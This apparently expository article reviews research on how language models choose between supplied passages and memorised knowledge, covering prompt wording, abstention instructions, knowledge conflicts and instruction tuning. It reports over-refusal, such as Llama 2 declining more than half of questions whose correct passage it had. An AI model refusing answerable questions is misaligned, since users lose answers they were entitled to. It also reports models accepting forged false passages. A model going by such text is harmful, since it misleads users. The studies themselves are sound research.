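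The best wording was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." It raised the share of strings in ChatGPT's responses that matched Wikipedia from 32.8 to 37.0 per cent on Natural Questions, while asking for information from Reddit lowered it to 26.5. FLAN-T5's share rose by about two fifths. The smaller models and a version of T5 without instruction tuning gained nothing.

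Accuracy improved less reliably. ChatGPT gained one point on Natural Questions and lost 1.2 on TriviaQA. Text that matches Wikipedia can also accompany a wrong answer. Asked what Smokey Bear says only you can do, one model replied "remember" and then explained memory in phrases found in Wikipedia. (The slogan is about preventing forest fires.)

These results concern how a model draws on parametric memory, so they are not evidence that "according to" makes it use a supplied passage. If the prompt contains a news item, "according to Wikipedia" could even direct the model away from it, so "based on the given text" is safer.

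### FLAN-T5 against GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

Models given the same prompt also differ in how closely they keep to a passage. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* tested FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B with a plain instruction to answer from the passages. When the prompt contained the correct passage, FLAN-T5 was the most faithful on all three sets of questions, with a K-Precision between 86 and 94 per cent, against 66 to 81 for GPT-3.5 and 65 to 76 for Llama 2.

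FLAN-T5's advantage counts for less because its instruction tuning included the training portions of two of the three sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It had not trained on the third, TopiOCQA, which consists of questions asked during a conversation, but its K-Precision there was still the highest, at 86.4 per cent against 69.6 for GPT-3.5. Its brief replies probably account for some of that lead, since a model that adds nothing to the answer has fewer chances to go beyond the passage.

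FLAN-T5 did less well on correctness, which the researchers measured by giving the models retrieved passages and scoring their answers by recall. On TopiOCQA it scored 52.5 per cent, against 67.4 for GPT-3.5 and 61.4 for Llama 2. It also trailed both on Natural Questions, despite having been trained on it, and led only on HotpotQA.

A short reply can also be entirely unfaithful to the passage. FLAN-T5, for example, was asked when manufacturers replaced lead with graphite in pencils. It answered "1835", although according to the passage pencils had never contained lead.

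### Permission to say "I don't know"

A search system will sometimes fetch a passage that does not contain the answer, and a model that always answers will then guess or rely on memory. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with "I don't know" among the options. The retrieved documents contained the answers to 63 of them. In one of the other 50 cases, the question was which African country the runner Mo Farah had been trafficked to Britain from, but the search returned a short biography of a gas campaigner.

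Under the base template, text-davinci-003 chose "I don't know" for only 30.6 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The combined template raised this to 87.8 per cent, and the model still answered every answerable question correctly. With three demonstrations and the combined template, Llama 2 recognised 91.8 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 88.7 per cent under the base template without demonstrations to 43.5 per cent.

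The downside was larger when models wrote their own responses. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* extended its instruction to tell models to respond "I don't know" if the passages did not contain or imply the answer. It then gave them either the correct passage or a related but irrelevant one ranked below the thousandth search result. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model declined to answer.

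| Model | Questions | Irrelevant passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | Natural Questions | 92.0 | 24.8 |
| FLAN-T5 | HotpotQA | 77.1 | 1.6 |
| FLAN-T5 | TopiOCQA | 40.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 98.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 98.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | TopiOCQA | 88.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 97.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama 2 | HotpotQA | 97.7 | 61.5 |
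| Llama 2 | TopiOCQA | 79.1 | 52.4 |

An ideal model would score 100 in the third column and 0 in the fourth. Llama 2 refused to answer more than half of the questions for which it had the right passage. Some of those refusals were probably justified, because annotators in a separate check found the supposedly correct passage irrelevant for 56 of 600 responses, but that is too few to explain the refusal rate. Alpaca, the fourth model, almost never declined under either condition, so the sentence had practically no effect on it.

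A user should therefore test an "I don't know" instruction on questions that the documents do answer. If the test contains only unanswerable questions, a model that refuses everything will get full marks.

### The same advice on newer models

Newer models more often have the opposite fault of answering when the passage is insufficient. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 open models by pairing each question with two nearly identical passages, one of which lacked the key information. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.3-70B refused 7.7 per cent of the time with the sufficient passage but answered 32.6 per cent of the time with the insufficient one. The figures for Gemma-4-31B were 7.5 and 23.0 per cent. There are exceptions, such as Olmo-3-7B, which refused 48.4 per cent of the time with a sufficient passage. These rates are not directly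 comparable with the older ones, because a passage with one fact missing is a harder test than a passage ranked below the thousandth search result.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers did not generally help. Of 12 Qwen models tested with and without this "thinking" mode, 10 answered more often from insufficient passages when it was on. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 27.9 to 56.6 per cent.

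Strict instructions can still lower accuracy. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models of 8 to 32 billion weights multiple-choice questions that included an "insufficient information" option. They told the models to answer only from context that applied to the question, not to correct it with outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or contradictory. When the only context was the correct statement, this instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 91.3 per cent.

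The instruction did help with passages that are true but about something else. If the question is about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015 and the passage gives the 2016 figure, the model should abstain under the instruction. On questions the models could answer closed-book, abstention in such cases rose from 12.2 to 77.9 per cent, and wrong answers taken from the passage fell from 29.3 to 15.1 per cent. Correct answers from memory fell from 56.8 to 7.0 per cent, as the instruction required.

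However, the instruction did not make the models follow a false passage more often. They gave the false passage's answer in 75.4 per cent of cases without the instruction and 69.4 per cent with it. Zhou and colleagues had found that prompt wording greatly increased text-davinci-003's use of false passages, but their main test did not include an instruction to abstain. Telling a model to abstain can apparently cancel the effect of telling it to follow the text.

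The order of passages also matters when two of them disagree. With no special instruction, Wang and colleagues' models chose the false passage's answer 38.1 per cent of the time when the false passage came before the correct one, and 3.9 per cent when it came after. In these prompts the question came before both passages, so the first passage was also the nearest to the question. Being first or being nearest could explain the difference, so a user who puts the question last should test both orders.

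Asking the model to check the passage can do harm. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used questions about news events, with true and false passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed if the two disagreed. The "Verify" prompt told the model to check that the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, then to answer mainly from the passage if it passed and abstain if it did not.

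On questions about events from before the models' training ended, Verify made answers worse with both true and false passages. GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer 74.8 per cent of the time, up from 42.7, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3 to 62.5 per cent, almost entirely because it abstained. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini gave the false passage's answer 87.0 per cent of the time, up from 33.9. When asked about a caucus that two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini under Verify accepted the invented name from the false passage but abstained when the true passage gave the real one.

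A fluent false passage is relevant and consistent, so it can pass the check. To separate the effect of the check from that of preferring the passage, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told models to prefer the passage but not to check it. They tested five models on 902 events that happened after the models' training had ended. Acceptance of false answers rose from between 82 and 95 per cent to about 97 per cent in all five. The models accepted fewer false answers with Verify than with this prompt, which suggests that the preference causes the harm and the checking slightly reduces it. The prompts differ in other wording too, so the comparison is rough.

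The 2023 finding that a few words can shift a model from memory to the passage therefore holds for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. The sizes of the shifts can't be compared, because Lai and Huang's baseline favoured memory, whereas Zhou and colleagues' base template favoured neither source. Neither Lai and Huang nor Wang and colleagues put counterfactual demonstrations in their prompts, so the evidence for those is older. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) later included the opinion-based template among three prompts for chatbots about Singapore government policy, but it tested whether models abstain when a fact is missing, not which source they follow when the two conflict.

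Lai and Huang offer a prompt for documents that may have been forged. It warns the model that the text may be misleading and tells it to put its own knowledge first. On events from before the models' training, all five models accepted fewer false answers with this prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. The prompt helps only when the model already knows the facts. On events from after its training, o4-mini still accepted 75.2 per cent of the false answers.

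The prompt would also be a poor choice for the Halden Motors question, because it tells the model to keep the outdated name. Lai and Huang mostly ask about single events, such as a nomination, and the answers do not go out of date, so this kind of error would barely affect their accuracy figures. Someone who supplies documents because the model is out of date should tell it to prefer them, and should keep false documents out by other means.

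## When a passage overrides a stored fact

Given the same instruction, a model may answer from one passage and ignore another. The two best-known studies seem to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often gave their memorised answers despite a conflicting passage, while Xie and colleagues (2023) found that models nearly always gave the passage's answer instead when the passage was fluent.

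### Two results that seem to disagree

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5 to answer questions from retrieved passages. When the test passages contained substituted names, the version trained on Natural Questions gave its memorised answer up to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the test set. A version trained on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, did so up to 75 per cent of the time. The Natural Questions version rarely gave the passage's answer more than half the time, and the NewsQA version gave it far less often. Many responses matched neither the memorised answer nor the passage's.

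Later papers reduce these results to single figures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises them by reporting that seven models answered from memory about 47 per cent of the time, which hides the gap between the two training sets. It also reports that Xie and colleagues' models followed a fluent passage about 96 per cent of the time, which fits ChatGPT better than some of the others. When the models received two passages against their memory and none for it, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7 per cent and PaLM2's was 15.8 per cent. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, Vicuna-7B's was 44.9 per cent.

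Xie and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the incoherence of substituted passages, but T5's training probably explains much of it. Longpre and colleagues report a memorisation ratio of 29.5 per cent on questions from the training set, 27.1 per cent on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and 1.5 per cent on new questions with new answers. The passages had substituted names in all three cases, so incoherence alone cannot account for the difference. The answers T5 recalled came mostly from its question-answering training, whereas Xie and colleagues tested more general knowledge.

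T5 also relied more on memory in the test when the team had trained it on less relevant search results, which often lacked the answer. Larger versions relied more on memory than smaller ones. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent for the version with 60 million weights to at least 50 per cent for the one with 11 billion.

### Coherence, length and repetition

Coherence still seems to matter. Xie and colleagues told each model to answer from the passage. When the passage had substituted names, the models often gave the answer from memory anyway, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. When ChatGPT had written the passage from scratch, the same models usually gave the passage's answer. The researchers read 50 of the remaining memory answers and found that 34 involved an ambiguous passage, a matter of common sense or a leading question.

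The passages written from scratch also contained invented evidence, so they were more detailed as well as more coherent. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured the effect of detail on 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, by comparing a bare false claim, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it. Every model gave the context's answer more often with the passage than with the bare claim, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). A bare claim is coherent, however, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of leftover clues in a substituted passage.

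Repeating a claim can work as well as adding detail. Stating the false claim twice led Pythia base models of every size to give the context's answer 85 to 97 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage helped models answer from it about as much as adding an explanation of the contradiction, and sometimes more.

A passage's length matters more when it contradicts the model's stored answer than when it supports that answer. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, and ChatGPT gave the opposing answer 56.7 per cent of the time. When they cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer, that share fell to 18.8 per cent. Shortening the supporting passage made almost no difference.

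At least in newer models, however, a single opposing sentence can override a stored fact. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time. Such a sentence has no supporting evidence, but it also has no clues to the true answer. Entity substitution may therefore be weak more because it leaves such clues behind than because it lacks persuasive detail.

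### Popular facts and earlier answers

Jeripity Venkata's study tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata facts. It split the questions into three equal groups by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page each month, and drew the false answers at random from other facts of the same type.

Each model answered every question under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In the second, the prompt also included the model's closed-book answer ("You said ..."). In the third, the question and the model's closed-book answer appeared as an earlier turn of the conversation, and the user then supplied the false sentence. The table gives context-following rates in per cent.

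| Model | Sentence alone | "You said ..." | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

Four of the five models were noticeably harder to correct once they had given an answer. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the third prompt included the words "New source disagrees" and the first did not. DeepSeek's low figure also suggests that it kept its own answer more often than it did. It gave neither answer in 25.5 per cent of cases, so it kept its own in only about 21 per cent. Still, a user who wants a document to correct a model would do well to supply it before the model answers, or to start a new conversation.

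In the third condition, models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was popular. Between the least and most popular groups, the rate fell from 95.3 to 71.7 per cent for Claude, from 94.6 to 71.0 for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6 to 53.8 for Llama. Gemini's hardly moved. The statistical model behind the main test was

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta \log(v+1),$$

where $P$ is the probability of following the sentence, $v$ is the number of monthly page views, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to the data. It leaves out responses that gave neither answer. The estimates of $\beta$ ran from −0.38 to −0.50. At GPT-5.5's value, a model that follows the sentence 95 per cent of the time for a subject with 100 views would follow it about 77 per cent of the time for one with 10,000.

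Popularity may be a proxy for whether the model knows the fact. The questions included ones the models could not answer, and closed-book accuracy ranged from 39.6 per cent for DeepSeek to 62.0 per cent for GPT-5.5. For an obscure film, the model's "own answer" may have been a guess. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* raised the same problem about low memorisation ratios. In the "You said" condition, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0 per cent of the questions it had answered wrongly closed-book, but on only 56.6 per cent of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference, though three of them followed the sentence so often in that condition that any difference had to be small.

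Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of popularity using capital cities, measuring a country's popularity by how often its name occurs in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, answers from memory were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect. They were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, and may have firmly learned the capitals of even rarely mentioned countries. The word counts may also be a poor guide to what was in Qwen's training data.

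Neither study provides much evidence about facts that change, such as who runs Halden Motors. Jeripity Venkata counted how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry and found no effect on which answer the models gave. But the sample consisted mostly of directors, authors and genres, which stay the same however often someone edits the entry.

### When the remembered answer is in the prompt

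Search systems often return passages that disagree with each other. Xie and colleagues imitated this by mixing passages that supported a model's stored answer with passages that contradicted it. These are the memorisation ratios on PopQA, in per cent:

| Passages for memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
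| 1 | 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 83.7 |

GPT-4 kept its stored answer half the time when one passage supported it and two opposed it. On the most popular questions, with one passage on each side, it kept its answer about 80 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which favoured the opposing answer with one passage on each side and its stored answer with two on each side. In the test with one passage on each side, each model wrote its own supporting passage, but ChatGPT wrote all the opposing ones. Other models may therefore have favoured their stored answers partly because the supporting passage was in a familiar style.

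The order of the two passages strongly affected some models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3 per cent when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 per cent when it came second, while GPT-4's barely changed.

A model's stored answer can influence its output even when the text does not support that answer. But when Kortukov and colleagues tested models with real documents that contradicted a wrong stored answer and gave the right one, the models kept the stored answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Averaged over six question sets, Llama2-7B gave the document's answer in 77.0 per cent of cases, its stored answer in 1.6 per cent and some other wrong answer in 21.3 per cent, so misreading the document caused far more errors than keeping the stored answer.

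Llama2-7B kept the old answer more often, by 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points, when that answer appeared somewhere in the document. To test whether the mention was the cause, the team blanked out the first token of the old answer. On Natural Questions this halved the rate of keeping the old answer from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent, but accuracy did not improve. Some of the affected responses had apparently changed from one wrong answer to another.

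Adding the old answer as "Unrelated text", as in the test described earlier, reduced accuracy more. On SQuAD, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 90.3 to 77.3 per cent. This matters in practice because a document that corrects a fact often mentions the old version. A news item about Halden Motors, for example, will probably name Anna Berg as well as Luis Ortega.

All the stored answers in these tests were wrong, and Llama 4's results suggest that wrong answers are easier to override than right ones. The low rates may therefore not apply to false passages about facts that a model reliably recalls.

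### Irrelevant text

An irrelevant passage can keep a model from giving an answer it knows, even when the passage contains no competing answer. Jeripity Venkata reports that in a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, six models failed to give more than 60 per cent of the answers they had known without a passage. For example, a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* may fail to do so after a passage on medieval poetry.

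Xie and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models search results about unrelated subjects. With one such result, ChatGPT gave its stored answer only 9.8 per cent of the time and chose "Uncertain" 72.0 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted "Uncertain" here because they had asked for answers that the evidence supported. Llama2-7B did much worse, taking its answer from the irrelevant result 92.4 per cent of the time.

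Both models performed better when the prompt also contained one passage supporting the stored answer and one contradicting it. Even so, Llama2-7B's share of irrelevant answers rose from 2.6 to 13.1 per cent as the number of irrelevant passages increased from one to three.

Irrelevant text can also change how often a model repeats a false claim from the prompt instead of answering from memory, but the direction of the change depends on the model. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between a false claim about a capital and the question. The share of answers that followed the claim rose by 63.8 points in Pythia-2.8B and fell by 38.8 in the base version of Ministral-3 3B. In Pythia-2.8B, that share was 92.5 per cent when the filler came after the claim and 40.7 per cent when it came before. The effect of an irrelevant search result is therefore hard to predict, which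 is a good reason to remove it.

### Plausibility and what the task asks for

A model may keep to its stored answer when the answer in the passage is implausible. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers in passages with names of the wrong type, such as an organisation where the text needed a person. When the original answer was a number or a date and the replacement was a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions like those in its training.

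Random replacement can create such cases. One false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's study made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama 4 did not follow some of these sentences, even when it had not already given an answer.

Sun and colleagues varied how plausible the passages contradicting a model's stored answer were. One of their questions is about what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's stored answer is a boulder, a passage attributing the grooves to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is implausible. The plausible passages came from real texts that supported a different answer to the same question. A language model wrote the implausible ones by editing passages that agreed with the stored answer.

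The researchers then used the same facts in five tasks:

- copying the relevant sentence from a passage
- answering only from the passage
- answering only from memory
- giving both the remembered view and the passage's view
- answering from two conflicting passages, with no instruction about which to prefer

In the memory task, the model was told to ignore the passage, and the correct response was its stored answer. GPT-5.2 gave the stored answer 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages had real support, so switching to their answer was not necessarily a factual error, but it did go against the instruction. Changing how strongly the instruction was worded changed the scores but not the pattern.

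The opposite failure occurred when the task was to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. In the copying task, contradictions made little difference. When given two conflicting passages, every model did better if the passage that contradicted its memory was implausible. On a measure that rewards reporting both answers, GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 in that case and 59.7 when both passages were plausible.

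Jeripity Venkata also compared the two instructions, using 100 of the PopQA questions and the same false sentences. One prompt told the model to use only the document, and the other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. Among responses that gave either the document's answer or the stored one, all five models gave the document's answer 100 per cent of the time under the first prompt. Under the second, that share fell to 6.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, 7.6 for Claude, 11.8 for Gemini, 50.6 for Llama and 70.8 for DeepSeek.

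These percentages leave out responses that gave neither answer. The breakdown by popularity implies that these were about a third of Claude's responses and half of Gemini's. Some may have been the models' own wrong answers. The instruction clearly stopped Claude and Gemini from copying the document, but they gave the true answer much less often than the low percentages suggest.

GPT-5.5 resisted the document in Jeripity Venkata's test far better than GPT-5.2 did in Sun and colleagues' memory task. The newer model may be better at this, but the tests also differed. Sun and colleagues used whole passages with real support, while Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence and a warning that it could be wrong. The GPT-5.2 result is therefore more relevant to anyone who needs a model to ignore a convincing document.

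Wording can change whether a model follows the passage or its memory, even when it names no source. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false claim about a capital, then tested whether it would choose the remembered capital or the false one. It chose the remembered capital 0.0 per cent of the time when asked in question-and-answer form, and 95.0 per cent of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". They gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so a chat user may see smaller swings. The result is still a reason not to judge a model's reliance on memory from a single prompt.

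### Changed software documentation

When a software library changes after a model's training ends, a programmer may paste the new documentation into the prompt. De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues, in *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, simulated this with two invented updates to NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. One added "_v2" to every function name, so that `np.mean` became `np.mean_v2`, and the other capitalised the name, as in `np.Mean`.

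Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters received the altered documentation and programming problems from a set of 159. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's ten attempts worked. The researchers ran each program on the altered library. They also changed any new names in the program back to the originals and ran it on ordinary NumPy, to find programs that were correct except that they used the old names.

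The largest model solved 81 per cent of the problems in the ordinary test and 68 per cent when the names were capitalised and the documentation explained the renaming rule. The gap is approximate because the two rates cover different numbers of problems. None of the programs that failed in the second test would have worked with the old names. The conflict therefore disrupted the model's programming in some way other than simply making it revert to those names.

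All the models did better when the documentation explained the rule than when it only listed the new functions. A programmer should therefore include the release notes that describe a change, as well as the new reference pages.

Small lapses also matter more in code than in answers to factual questions, because one wrong call can break a whole program. If a model used the new name correctly in 97 per cent of function calls, independently each time, it would get every call right in only 74 per cent of programs with ten calls.

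### Do three situations explain the disagreements?

Jeripity Venkata argues that the older findings no longer conflict when the studies are sorted into three situations. In the first, the prompt contains a document but nothing that brings up the model's own answer, so the document's quality matters most. In the second, the prompt also contains the model's answer or evidence for it, and the outcome depends mainly on how well the model has learned the fact. In the third, the task determines whether the model should use the document or its stored knowledge.

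The experiments give the scheme some support. The same questions and false sentences produced very different rates when the model had already answered, and different rates again when the instruction named a source. But the scheme does not explain the disagreement it starts from. It puts the studies by Longpre and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues in the first situation and attributes the gap between their results to coherence, which was already Xie and colleagues' explanation. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not varying coherence, and the scheme leaves out the training that gave T5 many of its memorised answers.

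A second supposed disagreement is between the finding that models accept a lone passage that contradicts their memory and the finding that they resist it when they also see a passage that supports their memory. The paper credits both findings to Augenstein and colleagues, but the identifier in that reference belongs to a paper by Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues had reported both results and had already linked the change to the supporting passage.

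The scheme's explanation for large numbers of passages is also inconsistent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) repeated the substitution tests with more realistic replacement answers. According to Jeripity Venkata, the memorisation ratio was below 3.6 per cent when models received 50 to 100 passages. Under the scheme, this is a shift from the second situation to the first. But the result is being compared with Longpre and colleagues' single-passage tests, which the scheme had already placed in the first situation. Repetition would explain the low ratio more simply.

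The scheme predicts that popularity should matter little when a model is given only a document. This held for four of the five models, but Llama 4 followed the lone sentence 94.7 per cent of the time for the least popular facts and 72.0 per cent for the most popular. Fouilhé and colleagues also used prompts containing only a claim and a question, and more than half of their models showed a frequency effect. Many of those were small or old base models, so the prediction may hold better for current commercial ones.

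The "You said" prompt is a harder case. It shows the model its own answer, which should create the second situation, but GPT-5.5 behaved almost exactly as it had with the sentence alone. Jeripity Venkata concludes that such prompts may belong to the first situation. But if we use a model's behaviour to determine which situation it was in, no result can contradict the scheme.

The scheme therefore relabels the older disagreements more than it explains them. It does identify two conditions to check when comparing context-following rates: whether the model's own answer was in the prompt and which source the instruction named. The results above add at least two more: whether the model had already learned the fact and whether the passage contained clues to the old answer.

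## What instruction tuning does to the use of context

Instruction tuning trains a model to do what users ask, often with text they supply, but it does not always make the model follow that text more closely than its base model does. In most direct comparisons, tuned models follow a single false sentence less often than base models do, while a fluent false passage sways both. Tests run during tuning also show that a model can get much better at following supplied text and then lose most of the gain.

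### A gain that further tuning reverses

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tuned three open base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on public collections of instructions and responses. Every 50 training steps, they tested how often the model gave the context's answer in a knowledge conflict.

One new test used biographies of 500 real people in which a program had systematically swapped names and achievements, to avoid the clues that entity substitution usually leaves. Another had 400 questions about invented events, such as an earthquake that moves Afghanistan's capital from Kabul to Herat. In a third, which had no passage, the model was given the words "Absence makes the heart grow" and had to end the phrase with "heavy". Most models will have memorised it with "fonder" at the end.

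Before tuning, Llama 2 7B gave the context's answer about 30 per cent of the time. Early in tuning on the TULU collection, the rate rose to about 60 per cent, then fell to about 35. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40 to almost 90 per cent before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard tests kept improving. One of those tests was SQuAD, where the passages are true, so a developer watching the scores would not have noticed the fall.

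Goyal and colleagues found this pattern in all three models and call it context-parametric inversion. The peak came well before the model had seen all the training data once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Adding an instruction to answer only from the context did not prevent the fall. Llama 2 7B still ended slightly above where it began, so the result does not show that tuning makes a model worse than its base version at using context.

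### The training examples behind the fall

Suppose a training example contains the sentence "Emmy loved playing the violin" and asks which instrument Emmy played. The model has to read the sentence to answer. If the name is Einstein instead, the model can also answer from memory. Goyal and colleagues call examples like the first context-critical and argue that examples like the second cause the fall in the model's use of context.

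Their argument depends on how strongly each example affects the weights. Training reduces $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so examples the model gets wrong have the most influence.

If $p$ starts at 0.1 for the Emmy example and 0.7 for the Einstein one, the pushes are 0.9 and 0.3. The Emmy example then dominates, and the model can improve on it only by using the context more. After some training, $p$ might be 0.98 and 0.9. The pushes are then 0.02 and 0.1, so the Einstein example dominates. If the model predicts "violin" better from memory than from the context, training now shifts it back towards memory.

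Goyal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a very small model with one layer. It receives a context token, a subject and a relation, such as "Chiang Mai", "Thailand" and "capital". The score of a possible answer $a$ is

$$z(a) = \alpha_c v_c(a) + \alpha_s v_s(a) + \alpha_r v_r(a),$$

where each $v$ is how strongly one of the three tokens points to $a$, and each $\alpha$ is the attention on that token, meaning the weight the model gives it. "Chiang Mai" points to itself and "Thailand" points to the memorised answer, Bangkok. The attention weights add up to 1, so when training moves attention to the subject, less is left for the other tokens. In the proof, the probability of the context's answer relative to the memorised one rises after the first training step and falls after the second.

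The proof assumes a suitable step size and at least as many context-critical examples as other examples. It also holds part of the model fixed. When that part can change, the model learns the facts in the context-critical examples too, and it gradually becomes able to answer the Emmy example from memory.

Experiments on Llama 2 7B are better evidence that the explanation applies to real models. The team first removed the 5 per cent of the Alpaca collection that mentioned countries or capitals. Reliance on context still fell in a test about capitals, so the model was not just learning facts that contradicted the test passages. Reliance also fell when the team kept only the examples that included context, about 30 per cent of the collection, and when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer.

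They then removed the quarter of the examples whose responses the model could predict best without the context. When the model was trained on the remaining examples, its reliance on context barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall at all with SQuAD. The smaller amount of training data cannot fully explain this, because reliance had still fallen when the model was trained on less than a third of Alpaca. The model trained on the filtered data did, however, score lower on the standard tests.

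### Training with and without passages

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares models tuned with relevant passages to models tuned without them. An earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), gives results for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each tuned on up to 29,000 examples. Training with passages raised the average score on 11 sets of questions by 3.8 to 6.3 points, and the score on a set of knowledge conflicts by 11.6 to 21.0 points.

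Training with passages could also weaken recall. When the test supplied no passage, models trained this way did about as well as those trained without passages, or worse. The effect depended on which tokens the training scored. In the main version, the model saw the passage, but training adjusted the weights only to predict the response. When training also rewarded predicting the passage, the model recalled more facts and made less use of supplied text. A model can predict a passage better by storing its facts, which makes the supplied text less necessary.

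These results are compatible with the fall that Goyal and colleagues saw on examples with context, because Lee and colleagues compared finished models and did not track one model through its tuning. Lee and colleagues also found that training on passages that largely matched what the model had already learned gave the best average, 59.2, against 53.6 for passages altered to contradict it and 49.1 for passages about invented things. This is harder to reconcile with Goyal and colleagues' account, which implies that the matching passages should do the most harm. However, most of the 11 test sets contain true passages, so the average may hide what happens when a passage contradicts what the model has learned.

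### The effect of the chat template

Chat software adds markers to a prompt to separate the user's text from the model's replies. A model learns this format, called a chat template, during tuning. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that the template can make a model worse at finding information in the prompt.

Researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text and asked language models to retrieve it. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models they tested, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters, made more errors than their base versions. Errors fell when the researchers removed the chat template, sometimes below the base model's level. Llama-2-13B-Chat returned 92.1 per cent of the key words with the template and 95.8 per cent without it. Tuning had therefore preserved the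 models' ability to retrieve the sentence, but the template partly suppressed it.

With the template, the models' attention also shifted from the user's text to their own reply. Manually increasing attention to the user's text brought Llama-2-13B-Chat back up to 93.8 per cent, but slightly lowered its score on a reading test that requires arithmetic. Like Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is training examples the model can answer without the user's text. But the hidden sentence doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so the test measures failures to find text and cannot show a preference for memory over the prompt.

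### Base and tuned models side by side

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of three small models on the same false claims. Each claim appeared either as one sentence, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball, or as a coherent counterfactual passage, for example about Messi's career in the NBA. The table gives context-following rates in per cent.

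| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
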